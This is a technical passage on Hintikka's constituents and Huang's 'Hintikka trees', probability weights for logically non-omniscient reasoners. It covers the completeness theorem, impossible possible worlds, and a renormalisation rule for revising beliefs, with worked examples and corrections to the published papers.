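2. By the reappearance test, one of the x₃ must be able to stand for x₁, so it must have an arrow to x₂.
3. Delete x₁. The description of x₂ now includes an individual with an arrow running into x₂.
4. Delete x₃ instead. This leaves the original depth-2 constituent, in which no individual has an incoming arrow. The two deletions give different results, so the refinement fails.

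To explain the effect of greater depth, Huang compares adding a quantifier to constructing an object. Considering the additional object can show that a description is impossible. Here the third quantifier reintroduces x₁, so the description can include how x₁ relates to x₂.

A small example shows how common such cases are. Suppose that individuals exist and none has an arrow to itself. Then for each x₁ there is an unrelated x₂, namely x₁ itself. There may also be an x₂ with an arrow from x₁ only, one with an arrow to x₁ only, or one with arrows both ways. Each of these three may be present or absent, which gives 2³ = 8 kinds of individual and 2⁸ − 1 = 255 constituents in which at least one kind exists. All 255 pass the check. In 12 of them, one-way arrows leave some individuals but reach none, and in another 12 the reverse is true. These 24 are impossible, and the other 231 are consistent.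 The argument just given, with the arrows reversed where necessary, exposes all 24 at depth 3.

### The completeness theorem

Greater depth eventually exposes every contradiction, because by the completeness theorem a constituent is inconsistent if and only if, at some depth, all its refinements are trivially inconsistent.

One direction has a short proof. A constituent is equivalent to the disjunction of its refinements at any greater depth. If all the refinements at some such depth are trivially inconsistent, no structure makes any of them true, so no structure makes the constituent true.

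For the other direction, suppose that at every depth at least one refinement passes the check. We need to find a structure that fits the constituent. We first arrange the refinements that pass in a tree, with the original constituent at the root. Removing the innermost layer from a refinement that passes leaves another that passes, so the parent of every node below the root is also in the tree. The tree has nodes at every depth, and each node has finitely many children.

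An infinite tree in which every node has finitely many children contains an endless path (Kőnig's lemma). The root has infinitely many nodes below it but only finitely many children, so at least one child also has infinitely many nodes below it. The same argument applies to that child, and repeating it gives the path. So if some descriptions survive at every depth, at least one line of refinements continues forever.

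The path is a sequence of increasingly detailed constituents, none trivially inconsistent. Nelte's proof uses it to build a structure one individual at a time. At each step, the proof picks a kind that the constituent marks as existing and names an individual of that kind. The next constituent on the path is one level deeper, so it can describe other individuals relative to the named one. The proof orders the kinds so that each eventually gets a named individual, and the check ensures that later descriptions agree with earlier ones. The named individuals form the structure's domain, and its arrows are those the descriptions affirm.

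Hintikka published a proof of the theorem in 1965, but Nelte found an error in it. When an earlier individual xᵢ reappears as xₖ₊₁, Hintikka assumes that putting xᵢ into the new description gives back the description of xₖ. This holds only if xᵢ is xₖ, because the description of an individual contains only atomic formulas that mention that individual. Nelte could neither prove the theorem for Hintikka's version of the check nor find a counterexample.

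Nelte therefore strengthened the reappearance test. Hintikka's version compares a returning individual only with the description of xₖ, but Nelte's also compares it with the descriptions of all the earlier individuals. In one of Nelte's examples, an arrow runs from x₁ to x₂ but not back, and x₃ has no arrow to or from x₁. Only one individual listed after x₃ relates to x₃ as x₁ does, but it cannot be x₁, because x₂ has an arrow to it and none to x₁. Nelte's test detects this conflict, which Hintikka's misses, and is strong enough to prove the theorem.

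Huang cites Nelte for the claim that some versions of the check are too weak for completeness, but Nelte shows only that Hintikka's version can miss a contradiction that the stronger version finds at the same depth. Nelte leaves open whether Hintikka's version eventually finds every contradiction as depth increases. Huang's construction does not depend on the answer, because it can use the stronger check.

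### What an algorithm can and cannot decide

The theorem gives a way to refute any inconsistent sentence:

1. Convert the sentence to distributive normal form.
2. Remove every trivially inconsistent constituent.
3. If none remain, stop, because the sentence is inconsistent.
4. Otherwise, replace each remaining constituent with its refinements one level deeper and return to step 2.

This procedure eventually stops if the sentence is inconsistent and runs forever if it is consistent. While it is running, nobody can tell from the survivors alone whether a contradiction will appear later.

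For a fixed vocabulary and depth, there are only finitely many constituents, so a program could correctly classify each one as consistent or inconsistent by looking it up in a finite table. But if the vocabulary has a predicate with two or more places, no single algorithm can produce the correct table for every depth. Such an algorithm, combined with the conversion to normal form, would decide whether any sentence is valid, which Church's theorem rules out.

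No algorithm can compute how deep the search must go for every depth d. For each d, some greater depth e is enough to expose every inconsistent constituent of depth d. If an algorithm could compute e, or any larger number, from d, it could refine every constituent of depth d to that depth and identify all the inconsistent ones, which no algorithm can do for every d.

Nelte proves that no algorithm can compute even the number of consistent constituents at each depth. Someone who knew this number would also know how many were inconsistent, and could keep refining until the check had exposed that many. The remaining constituents would all be consistent, which would again give the table.

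A better check can still find some contradictions sooner. For example, a rule that one-way arrows must both leave and arrive would reject the 24 impossible constituents at depth 2. But no check that always finishes can reject every inconsistent constituent at every depth while accepting every consistent one.

### Impossible possible worlds

One way to describe an agent that is not logically omniscient is to use contradictions that the check has not yet found. In *Impossible Possible Worlds Vindicated* (1975; reprinted as Hintikka and Hintikka 1989), Hintikka defended his possible-worlds analysis of knowledge against the charge that it makes everyone omniscient. He accepted that omniscience is an "obviously mistaken" assumption and that the analysis would face a serious objection if it were committed to it.

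Hintikka's answer was to let an agent's scenarios include worlds that only seem possible. As Huang explains, such an "impossible possible world" is an inconsistent constituent that becomes trivially inconsistent only at a depth greater than its own. The constituent in which arrows leave but never arrive is an example. An agent that counts it among its scenarios at depth 2 does not know the valid sentence "if some individual has an outgoing arrow, then some individual has an incoming arrow". The agent can learn the sentence by going to depth 3. A belief tree assigns weights to these scenarios.

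No ordinary structure fits an inconsistent constituent, but in 1975 the logician Veikko Rantala proposed urn models, which can describe what an agent takes to be possible when it accepts one. He compared the quantifiers in a sentence to successive draws from an urn of individuals. In an ordinary structure, every individual goes back after each draw and the contents stay the same, whereas in an urn model the available individuals may change between draws.

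The example needs only two individuals, a and b, with a single arrow from a to b. Suppose only a is available on the first draw, and both are available on the second. The first individual drawn is always a, which has an outgoing arrow and no incoming one. The second can be a again, which has no arrow to or from a, or b, which has an arrow from a. The impossible constituent is therefore true in this urn model.

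With two draws, the check cannot detect that the urn has changed, because neither individual has an arrow to itself. A third draw reveals the change. If someone draws a and then b, and a is still available, then b has an incoming arrow, which nothing available on the first draw had. If a is no longer available, the reappearance test fails. Hintikka proposed admitting only urn models whose changes are too subtle to notice at the depth in question.

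The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) distinguishes between impossible worlds where laws of logic fail and the narrower class where some sentence and its negation both hold. Rantala's changing urns can be impossible only in the broader sense. In the example, swapping two occurrences of "there exists" can turn a true sentence into a false one, which never happens in an ordinary structure. But "not" keeps its usual meaning, so no sentence is true together with its negation.

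According to the encyclopedia, rational agents typically reject obvious impossibilities but remain open to subtle ones. Jago tries to capture this by letting agents consider only genuine possibilities and non-obvious impossibilities. His approach uses rules of proof to relate worlds, but the length of a proof may not match how obvious its conclusion is. Bjerring raised other objections in 2013.

Quantifier depth is a similarly imperfect measure of obviousness. Almost anyone can see that an arrow must end somewhere, but Hintikka's check misses this at depth 2. Yet it can, in principle, find a fault in a depth-3 constituent far too long for anyone to read. "Trivially inconsistent" therefore means that a particular mechanical check can find the inconsistency at a given depth, and an agent that relies on the check may be unsure of things that people find obvious.

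## Assigning probabilities to the tree of descriptions

An agent that cannot tell which constituents are impossible can still divide its belief among them. At a single depth, any weights that add up to 1 will do, because the constituents are mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive. But an agent has beliefs about sentences of different depths, and constituents of different depths overlap. "There are red individuals and no others" describes the same worlds as its 15 refinements at depth 2 together, only in less detail. The weights at one depth must therefore agree with those at the next, and a tree of constituents ensures that they do.

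### From a graph to a tree

The constituents form a graph, with an edge from each constituent to each of its refinements one level deeper and the trivially true constituent of depth 0 at the top. This graph may not be a tree, because under the looser definition in Huang's 2019 paper, an inconsistent constituent can refine several others. For example, the constituent in which only kind 1 exists refines "red individuals and no others" if judged by the x, and "red individuals and others" if judged by the y.

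If each parent's weight must equal the total weight of its refinements, a refinement with two parents is counted twice. Suppose there is only one such refinement and it has weight 0.1. If the depth-2 weights add up to 1, the depth-1 weights then add up to 1.1.

The 2019 paper solves this by keeping one edge and deleting the other. No structure satisfies a shared refinement, so the parent that loses it is still equivalent to the disjunction of its remaining refinements. The paper doesn't specify which edge to keep. Some sequences of choices could leave an inconsistent constituent with no children, which would force its weight to be 0.

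Huang's 2020 paper makes each constituent a child of its prefix, which is the constituent that remains after deleting the deeper one's innermost layer of quantifiers. If a constituent has no prefix, the algorithm assigns it any parent that it refines in the looser sense, or any constituent of the right depth if it refines none.

The result depends on which statements one deletes the layer from. A constituent states which kinds of individual exist and which do not, and the appendix to the 2020 paper deletes the layer from both sorts of statement. "No individual of kind 2 exists" then becomes "no red individual exists", which does not follow from it. If kind 1 exists and kind 2 does not, the deletion leaves both "a red individual exists" and "no red individual exists". Under this reading, only 4 of the 256 depth-2 constituents in the one-predicate language have a prefix.

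The rule works as intended if one deletes the layer only from the kinds that exist, as in the earlier count of refinements. Every constituent then has exactly one prefix, which it entails, so the edges form a tree without any arbitrary choices. Every constituent also has at least one child, because one can always add some list of further individuals to its innermost descriptions.

### Weights on the tree

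A Hintikka tree, or belief tree, gives each constituent δ a weight H(δ) between 0 and 1 such that

- the root has weight 1, and
- H(δ) is the sum of H(δ′) over all children δ′ of δ.

The weights at each depth then add up to 1. This is true at depth 0, where the root is the only constituent. If it is true at depth d, it is also true at depth d + 1, because the weight of each constituent at depth d is the sum of its children's weights, and each constituent at depth d + 1 has only one parent.

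These conditions do not mention consistency. Two special types of tree do:

- A reasonable tree gives positive weight to every constituent that is not trivially inconsistent. The agent never rules out a description that its mechanical check cannot refute.
- An omniscient tree gives zero weight to every inconsistent constituent and positive weight to every consistent one.

Huang calls an omniscient tree a "depth Hintikka tree", after Hintikka's distinction between two measures of information, which D'Agostino and Floridi (2008) summarise in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*. On the traditional account, the content of a sentence is 1 minus its probability, so a logical truth has no content and a valid deduction never adds any. Hintikka called this measure depth information. No algorithm can compute it in general, and he found the idea of information that nobody can calculate "well-nigh absurd".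 He therefore added a second measure, surface information, which an algorithm can compute and deduction can increase.

The 2019 paper's definition of a depth tree is too weak because it requires only that inconsistent constituents have zero weight. The machine described earlier, which assigns probability 1 to every sentence true in the structure with two individuals and an arrow each way, corresponds to a tree that meets this definition. That tree assigns probability 1 to many sentences that are not valid, and it is easy to compute, although the paper states that no depth tree is computable. Requiring positive weight on every consistent constituent fixes both problems. The weights then define a coherent probability that is positive for every consistent sentence, and no algorithm can compute such a probability if the language has a relation like R.

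The paper also mistakenly lists depth trees as examples of reasonable trees. A reasonable tree must give positive weight to the constituent in which arrows leave but never arrive, because that constituent passes the check at depth 2. But an omniscient tree must give it zero weight, because it is inconsistent.

### Belief in a sentence

An agent's belief in a sentence φ is the total weight of the constituents in its distributive normal form:

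B(φ) = sum of H(δ) over all δ in the normal form of φ.

The normal forms here come from the procedure that works outwards from the innermost part of a sentence.

This example again uses the one-predicate language, with weight 1/4 on each depth-1 constituent. It follows the prefix rule, and each constituent divides its weight equally among its children. The 16 constituents in the normal form of W, "for every x there is a y with P(x) if and only if P(y)", allow only kinds 1 and 2 (red) and kinds 5 and 7 (not red). Each pair has 3 non-empty selections, so 3 × 3 = 9 of the 16 constituents contain both red and non-red individuals, 3 contain only red ones, 3 contain only non-red ones, and 1 contains no individuals.

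| Depth-1 constituent | Weight | Children | Weight of each child | Children that agree with W | Contribution to B(W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red individuals and others | 1/4 | 225 | 1/900 | 9 | 0.01 |
| Red individuals only | 1/4 | 15 | 1/60 | 3 | 0.05 |
| No red individuals, but some others | 1/4 | 15 | 1/60 | 3 | 0.05 |
| No individuals | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.25 |

So B(W) = 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.36.

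The conversion procedure gives the depth-1 sentence "for every x, P(x) or not P(x)" all four depth-1 constituents, so the agent believes it to degree 1. This sentence and W are both valid and therefore equivalent, but the agent doubts W and believes "not W", which is inconsistent, to degree 0.64. All of that 0.64 is on impossible constituents that the check for trivial inconsistency would detect, so an agent that ran the check and revised its weights would become certain of W.

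The agent's confidence in W also depends on its beliefs about colour, although W is true whatever the colours are. Given a world with only red individuals, 3 of the 15 equally weighted descriptions agree with W, so the agent assigns W a probability of 0.2. This probability is 9/225 = 0.04 given a world with both colours, and 1 given an empty world.

### Equal weights at every depth

Huang first describes the "uninformative" tree, which gives all constituents of the same depth the same weight. In the one-predicate language, this means 1/4 each at depth 1 and 1/256 each at depth 2. Under the prefix rule, these weights break the summing condition. The children of the four depth-1 constituents have total weights of 225/256, 15/256, 15/256 and 1/256, when each total should be 1/4. The 2020 paper combines the uniform weights with the prefix rule, so it has this problem.

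The summing condition requires each depth-1 constituent to have 256/4 = 64 children, which is possible if one gives up the prefix rule. Each depth-1 constituent keeps its one consistent child and gets 63 of the 252 inconsistent ones, which can go under any parent because they entail everything. The same method works at greater depths, because the number of constituents is always a power of 2 that divides evenly among the parents, and there are always enough inconsistent constituents to fill the remaining places.

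When each depth-1 constituent has 64 children, the agent believes W to degree 16/256 = 0.0625, compared with 0.36 under the prefix rule. In both trees, each depth-1 constituent has weight 1/4, and every constituent divides its weight equally among its children. The two agents disagree about a theorem only because they place impossible descriptions under different parents.

Uniform weights are also far from neutral. U, "some individual has arrows running to every individual", entails V, "every individual has an arrow running into it". Yet of the 2^512 depth-2 constituents, V has only 2^480 in its normal form, and U has all but 2^480. The uninformative agent therefore believes V to degree 2^−32, or about one in 4.3 billion, and is almost certain of U. Its belief in the valid sentence "if U then V" is about one in two billion. Nearly all its weight is on impossible constituents, most of which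 are in U's normal form but not in V's. The agent's strong opinions reflect only the way the definition generates impossible combinations.

### Weights from known examples

The 2020 paper suggests a more informed way to choose weights. Suppose that an agent knows M structures and can check which of them fit a given constituent. Huang starts from a score of 1 minus the number of known structures in which the constituent is false, divided by M + α, where α is a small positive number. If k of the M structures fit the constituent, the score is

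1 − (M − k)/(M + α) = (k + α)/(M + α).

A constituent that the agent has refuted gets a score of 0. Each constituent then divides its weight among its children in proportion to their scores. In effect, every unrefuted child starts with α points and gains one for each known structure that fits it.

With α = 1 in the one-predicate language, an agent that knows no structures divides every weight equally, which gives B(W) = 0.36 as before. Suppose it then considers ten structures, each with only red individuals. "Red individuals only" now has 11 of the 14 points at depth 1, so its weight rises from 0.25 to about 0.79. Among its 15 children, the one consistent child has 11 points and the other 14 have one each. The three children that agree with W have 13 of these 25 points. B(W) therefore rises from 0.36 to about 0.50, although the agent has neither proved W nor refuted any constituent.

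The method treats an example as evidence both that a kind of world is possible and that the actual world is likely to be of that kind. A structure with only red individuals shows only that such a world is possible, which is relevant to W, but it also raises the agent's belief that everything is red.

### How equivalent sentences come apart

Huang gives a general proof that equivalent sentences can have different probabilities. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be two different inconsistent constituents of the same depth. Both δ₁ and "δ₁ and δ₂" are false in every structure, so they are equivalent. The normal form of δ₁ is δ₁ itself, which has positive weight in the uninformative tree. The normal form of "δ₁ and δ₂" contains only the constituents common to the normal forms of δ₁ and δ₂. There are none, so belief in the conjunction is 0.

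This argument works for any tree that puts positive weight on δ₁, so the problem with the uninformative tree does not affect it. In the worked example, let δ₁ be the constituent in which only kind 1 exists and δ₂ the one in which only kind 3 exists. The agent believes δ₁ to degree 1/60 and "δ₁ and δ₂" to degree 0.

Belief is still not arbitrary. Huang lists these constraints:

- **Negation.** B(not φ) = 1 − B(φ).
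- **Conjunction.** B(φ and ψ) is at most the smaller of B(φ) and B(ψ).
- **Disjunction.** B(φ or ψ) is at least the larger of B(φ) and B(ψ).
- **"There is".** B(there is an x such that φ) is at least the weight of the heaviest constituent in the sentence's normal form.
- **"For all".** B(for all x, φ) is at most 1 minus the weight of the heaviest constituent in the normal form of "there is an x such that not φ".

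These follow from the way normal forms combine. "Or" merges two lists of constituents, "and" keeps the constituents they share, and "not" gives the constituents missing from a list. The usual addition rule also holds exactly, so B(φ or ψ) = B(φ) + B(ψ) − B(φ and ψ). The disjunction rule excludes the person described earlier who is 90% sure of A and 10% sure of "A or B", provided the agent sees the second sentence in that form.

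The rules for conjunction and disjunction need a condition that the paper does not state. When two sentences have different depths, the conversion must replace the shallower sentence's constituents with their children in the agent's own tree. For example, in the tree with 64 children for each depth-1 constituent, "no individual is red" has belief 1/2 at depth 1. If the agent instead refined this sentence by prefixes, it would find only 15 + 1 = 16 constituents at depth 2, with a total weight of 1/16. Since "W and not W" has an empty normal form, belief in "no individual is red, or W and not W" would also be 1/16, which is below the 1/2 that the disjunction rule requires. Using the 128 children in the agent's own tree gives 1/2.

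The quantifier rules are weak. In the worked example, the normal form of "some individual is red" has two constituents, each with weight 1/4, so the belief is 1/2, but the rule guarantees only that it is at least 1/4. Gaifman's stronger condition ties the probability of "there is an x such that φ" to the probabilities of φ for particular individuals, whereas the rule for belief trees refers to kinds. Hutter and colleagues found that Gaifman's condition is incompatible with giving every satisfiable sentence positive probability. A reasonable tree always gives these sentences positive probability, because each has a consistent constituent in its normal form, and that constituent has positive weight.

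No constraint requires the agent to respect entailment in general. The uninformative agent is almost certain of U and almost certain that V is false.

### Infinitely detailed descriptions

A deeper constituent can always add detail to a given one. An infinite path that starts at the root and moves to a child at every step gives a description with no limit on its depth. We can extend the weights to these paths by assigning probability H(δ) to the set of all paths through a constituent δ. This set divides into the paths through each of δ's children, so the summing condition makes the probabilities consistent.

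A standard theorem extends these values to a unique probability measure on all sets built from the original sets by complements and countable unions. The theorem requires the probabilities to add up over infinitely many disjoint sets, but Huang's proof mentions only finitely many. Kőnig's lemma easily fills this gap. Since each constituent has finitely many children, the paths through a constituent can't be divided into infinitely many non-empty sets that each consist of the paths through a single constituent.

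Every structure determines one path, made up of the constituents that are true in that structure. Conversely, if every constituent on a path is consistent, then by compactness some structure satisfies them all, and the path determines the truth value of every sentence in the language. If a path reaches an inconsistent constituent, every constituent below it is also inconsistent, and the path describes an impossible world in increasing detail.

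In the one-predicate language only four paths are consistent, one through each depth-1 constituent. An omniscient agent might give each of them probability 1/4. If the agent in the worked example keeps dividing weights equally for ever, only the "No individuals" path keeps its 1/4, because it has a single child at every depth. The other three consistent paths, which describe worlds that contain something, have positive weight at every finite depth, but they lose some of it to impossible siblings at each step, and their probability shrinks to 0. In the limit, the remaining 3/4 is all on impossible worlds.

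### What the number means

B(φ) cannot be the agent's confidence that φ is provable, although Huang suggests this by describing it as belief in the "validity" of φ. An omniscient agent with weight 1/4 on each depth-1 constituent believes "some individual is red" to degree 1/2. If B measured confidence in provability, the value would be 0, because the agent knows that an empty structure makes the sentence false. If B measured confidence in consistency, the value would be 1, because the agent also knows that some structure makes the sentence true.

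The negation rule, which requires the probabilities of a sentence and its negation to add up to 1, also excludes both readings. Neither "some individual is red" nor its negation is provable, so an omniscient agent's confidence in their provability would add up to 0. Both are consistent, so its confidence in their consistency would add up to 2.

B(φ) is most naturally read as the agent's confidence that φ is true in one particular world, either the actual world or a structure the agent has in mind. Hutter and colleagues read probabilities of sentences this way, and hold that a sentence nobody has proved false has a small chance of being true in the intended interpretation. The weight of a constituent is then the agent's confidence that this world fits the description. If the constituent is inconsistent, that confidence is misplaced, but the agent does not know that yet.

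On this reading, a single probability can combine ignorance of facts with ignorance of logic. In the worked example, the agent's probability of 1/2 for "some individual is red" reflects only ignorance of facts, and a logically omniscient agent could share it. Its probability of 0.36 for W reflects only ignorance of logic. Both kinds of ignorance affect its probability for "some individual is red, and W", which is only 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06 even though the sentence is equivalent to "some individual is red". The number 0.06 alone doesn't show how much of the doubt a proof could remove.

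One also cannot use the tree to calculate the agent's confidence that W is provable. W is valid if and only if all 240 constituents outside its normal form are inconsistent. The tree gives the agent's degree of belief in each of these constituents, but not the probability the agent assigns to all of them being inconsistent.

The 2019 paper misstates what an omniscient agent believes. It claims that such an agent gives probability 1 to valid sentences and 0 to all others, and its proof assumes that the normal form of any sentence that is not valid contains only inconsistent constituents. That is true only of inconsistent sentences. The correct statement has three parts:

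- A valid sentence has probability 1, because its normal form contains every consistent constituent of its depth.
- An inconsistent sentence has probability 0, because its normal form contains no consistent constituent.
- Any other sentence has a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Some structure makes it true and another makes it false, so there are consistent constituents with positive weight both inside and outside its normal form.

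The paper illustrates an intermediate value with a sentence whose three constituents have weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. These sum to 0.9, not 0.8 as in the caption. The paper calls the sentence "independent" with respect to the agent's current beliefs. This describes those beliefs correctly, but the sentence may still be provable, as W is.

### Theories that leave one possibility at each depth

The different readings of B agree if the agent accepts axioms that settle every sentence. Logicians call a theory with such axioms complete. Huang's example is the theory of dense linear orders without endpoints, which describes the order of both the rational and the real numbers. Here R(x, y) means "x is less than y". Under the axioms, any two different individuals are comparable, another individual lies between them, and there is no first or last individual.

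A complete theory allows exactly one constituent at each depth. It must prove or refute every constituent, but it cannot prove two of the same depth, because they exclude each other, or refute them all, because one must be true. For dense linear orders, the remaining depth-1 constituent states that there are individuals and none is less than itself. The depth-2 constituent adds that each individual has some individuals below it and some above it, and that the rest, including itself, are neither. The integers in their usual order also fit both descriptions. They first differ from the rational numbers at depth 3, where a constituent can express that between any two numbers there is another.

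An agent that knows all the consequences of these axioms has a tree with a single path of weight 1, so it believes every sentence to degree 0 or 1. A sentence is true in the intended world exactly when it is provable from the axioms, and also exactly when it is consistent with them, so an intermediate degree of belief can only come from not knowing what the axioms imply.

The axioms of group theory are not complete. The order of multiplication matters in some groups but not in others, so several constituents remain once the depth is great enough to express the difference. Even an agent that knew every theorem about groups could be unsure whether a particular group was commutative. Huang calls the number of remaining constituents at each depth the dimension of a theory. This dimension is always 1 for a complete theory, but no algorithm can compute it for the theory of groups.

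## Revising the probabilities when a description is refuted

A Hintikka tree represents an agent's beliefs at one moment. When the agent discovers that a constituent is impossible, it must move that constituent's weight to others so that the weights at each depth still add up to 1. In 1970 Hintikka described in one paragraph how the weight should move. Huang defined this mathematically and called the operation renormalisation.

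### The algorithm

Suppose that the agent refutes a constituent δ of depth d. It then revises its tree as follows:

1. Set the weight of δ and all its descendants to 0.
2. Climb from δ to the nearest ancestor that still has a descendant of depth d with positive weight. Call this ancestor ρ, and set the weight of every constituent between ρ and δ to 0.
3. Let Z be the total weight of ρ's children before the refutation, and let Z⁺ be the total weight of those children that survive it.
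4. Multiply the weights of the surviving children and all their descendants by Z/Z⁺.

The weight of ρ does not change, and neither does any weight outside its branch. Read literally, Huang's definition would also eliminate every constituent below ρ deeper than d, because it defines survival only down to depth d. Huang evidently intends a deeper constituent to survive if its ancestor at depth d does.

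Huang illustrates the rule with three depth-1 constituents, a, b and c, each with weight 1/3. At depth 2 the agent finds that every refinement of b is inconsistent, so the nearest ancestor with surviving descendants is the root. Here Z = 1 and Z⁺ = 2/3, which gives a factor of 3/2. The weights become 1/2, 0 and 1/2, and the weights below a and c also grow by half. If even one refinement of b had survived, all three weights would have stayed at 1/3.

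### Refuting the 252 impossible constituents

In the one-predicate example, each of the four depth-1 constituents has weight 1/4, which is split equally among its children. Only one child of each is consistent. The check for trivial inconsistency refutes the other 252 children, of which 224 belong to "red individuals and others", 14 to "red individuals only", and 14 to "no red individuals, but some others".

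Every depth-1 constituent still has a surviving child, so each keeps its weight of 1/4 and passes all of it to that child. The table compares this result with ordinary Bayesian conditioning, in which the agent removes the 252 constituents and divides each remaining depth-2 weight by their sum.

| Depth-1 constituent | Its consistent child before the check | After renormalisation | After ordinary conditioning |
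|---|---|---|---|
| Red individuals and others | 1/900 | 1/4 | 1/256 |
| Red individuals only | 1/60 | 1/4 | 15/256 |
| No red individuals, but some others | 1/60 | 1/4 | 15/256 |
| No individuals | 1/4 | 1/4 | 225/256 |

The four surviving weights in the second column are 1/900, 15/900, 15/900 and 225/900, which add up to 256/900. Dividing each weight by this total gives the last column.

All four surviving descriptions are in the normal form of W, "for every x there is a y with P(x) if and only if P(y)". Renormalisation and ordinary conditioning therefore both raise the agent's belief in W from 0.36 to 1, which is correct because W is valid. Renormalisation leaves belief in "some individual is red" at 1/2 and raises belief in the equivalent sentence "some individual is red, and W" from 0.06 to 1/2, so the two now agree. Ordinary conditioning instead lowers belief in "some individual is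 red" from 1/2 to 1/16 and makes the agent 88% confident that nothing exists.

### Renormalisation or ordinary conditioning

Huang presents renormalisation as a form of Bayesian update, which Huang's 2020 paper more accurately calls "local". A single refutation amounts to conditioning inside the branch below ρ while holding the weight of ρ fixed. This is a case of Richard Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence, in which an agent first sets the probabilities of some exclusive alternatives and then conditions within each. Renormalisation matches ordinary conditioning when ρ is the root. The two also agree after a whole round of refutations if every constituent one level up loses the same fraction of its weight. This happens in the tree that gives each depth-1 constituent 64 children, because each constituent loses 63/64 of its weight and both methods leave 1/4 on each surviving child.

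Ordinary conditioning preserves the relative odds of any two surviving descriptions, an advantage this renormalisation lacks. Before the check, the agent considered the consistent child of "no individuals" 225 times as probable as the consistent child of "red individuals and others". The check refuted neither, but after renormalisation the agent considers them equally probable.

A bookmaker could exploit this change. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if there are no individuals and is refunded if the true description is one of the 252 impossible ones. Before the check, the agent's fair price for the ticket is 225/256 of a dollar, or about 88 cents. After the check, an agent that renormalises will sell the ticket back for 25 cents. The agent has lost 63 cents whether or not there are any individuals. But the bookmaker must know in advance which constituents the check will refute, so this argument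 has the same weakness as the betting argument for coherence.

The case for renormalisation begins with the fact that the odds of 225 to 1 reflect only the number of children each parent has. The agent had no evidence that the world was empty, yet ordinary conditioning favours "no individuals" as if evidence had counted heavily against the other three descriptions.

The distortion grows with depth. The consistent child of "red individuals only" is the depth-2 constituent in which only kind 2 exists. At depth 3, kind 2 splits into 15 more detailed kinds, and any non-empty selection of them gives a refinement, so this constituent has 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 children, only one of which is consistent. If the agent again divides weights equally and conditions on the constituents not refuted at depth 3, its belief that anything exists drops to about four in a million. With further depth this belief approaches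 0, so in the limit the agent would become certain that the world is empty merely because it had ruled out contradictions.

A different starting tree could prevent this, but only if each of the other three consistent paths kept some probability in the limit. Along these paths, the share of each constituent's weight that goes to its consistent child would have to approach 1 as the depth increased. In effect, the agent would have to favour the right refinements before checking them.

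Renormalisation avoids the problem because a branch keeps its original probability as long as any part of it survives. An agent that has refuted 14 of the 15 refinements of "red individuals only", and has not yet examined the last, is as confident in that constituent as it was at the start. If the last one fails too, its confidence drops to 0 in one step. This does no harm when the weights of the refinements reflect only the number of combinations. But if the agent had good reasons for its weights, the failure of the refinements it thought most likely would be evidence against the whole branch, and renormalisation would leave the branch's probability unchanged.

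### What renormalisation preserves

Renormalisation preserves the summing condition. The surviving children of ρ had total weight Z⁺, and multiplying by Z/Z⁺ brings the total back to Z, the weight of ρ. Further down the tree, the weights of a surviving parent and its children all grow by the same factor, so the children's weights still sum to the parent's. Huang's 2020 paper compares this to conservation of energy, since reasoning moves plausibility from one possibility to another without changing the total.

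The order of refutations does not matter. Huang proves this for constituents of the same depth by working through many cases, but there is a shorter argument. Renormalisation never changes the ratio between the weights of two surviving siblings, because any factor that applies to one applies to the other. If H gives the weights before a series of refutations and H′ the weights afterwards, every surviving constituent δ satisfies

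H′(δ) = H′(parent of δ) × H(δ) / (total H of the surviving children of that parent).

The root always has weight 1, so this formula determines all the new weights from the top down. The new weights depend on which constituents survive but not on the order in which the agent refuted the others, and the formula also covers refutations at different depths. It requires only that some constituent with positive weight survive at each depth. This holds if the agent gives positive weight to every consistent constituent and refutes only inconsistent ones.

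Huang also states that a reasonable tree stays reasonable when the agent refutes trivially inconsistent constituents, which is false if taken literally. A reasonable tree must give positive weight to the depth-2 constituent in which arrows leave but never arrive. Once the agent has refuted all of that constituent's refinements at depth 3, renormalisation sets its weight to 0, so the tree is no longer reasonable.

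The claim holds if what counts as "reasonable" depends on how far the agent has checked. After a check to depth d, every constituent with at least one depth-d refinement that passes should have positive weight. Renormalisation preserves this property, so a consistent constituent always keeps some weight, because it has a consistent refinement at every depth.

### Convergence to an omniscient tree

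Suppose an agent starts with a reasonable tree and works through the depths in order, refuting every trivially inconsistent constituent of depth 1, then of depth 2, and so on. Huang proves that the weights converge to those of an omniscient tree, and notes that Hintikka proved an analogous result in 1970, that depth information is the limit of surface information. Huang's proof uses the claim about reasonable trees as literally stated, but the corrected version is enough.

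The proof can follow the constituents of a single depth d, of which there are finitely many:

- **Inconsistent constituents.** By the completeness theorem, each one has some depth at which all its refinements are trivially inconsistent. When the agent has checked that depth, the constituent's weight is 0, and multiplication can never make it positive again.
- **Consistent constituents.** The weight of each starts above 0 and never falls. It rises when a sibling dies or when the weight of its parent rises.

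Once the agent has gone deep enough to expose every inconsistent constituent of depth d, the weights at depth d no longer change. Any later refutation concerns a descendant either of a consistent constituent of depth d or of one that already has weight 0. In the first case, the consistent constituent still has surviving descendants, so it keeps its weight, and the refuted descendant's weight is redistributed within that constituent's branch.

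The agent's belief in a sentence of depth d depends only on the weights at depth d, so it changes finitely many times and then reaches its final value exactly, rather than only converging to it. Ordinary conditioning does not guarantee this. In the example above, belief that the world is empty keeps rising at every depth, and three consistent depth-1 constituents have weight 0 in the limit, so the limit is not an omniscient tree.

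The final tree depends on the starting tree. The agent with belief 0.36 in W and the agent with belief 0.0625 in W both end with 1/4 on each depth-1 constituent, since they differed only in how they arranged the impossible constituents. An agent that began with weight 1/2 on "no individuals" would keep that 1/2. All three would be certain of W, but the third would still disagree with the others about whether anything exists, because convergence removes only ignorance of logic, not ignorance of facts.

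### How beliefs change on the way

An agent's belief in a valid sentence can fall before it reaches 1. In the one-predicate example, two of the impossible children of "red individuals only" are in the normal form of W. If the agent refutes these two first, their weight spreads over the 13 remaining children, only one of which is in that normal form. The agent's belief in W then falls from 0.36 to about 0.33.

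The same can happen when the agent completes the check at each depth before going on. Take the language with the arrow relation R and the valid sentence

S: "if some individual has an outgoing arrow, then some individual has an incoming arrow".

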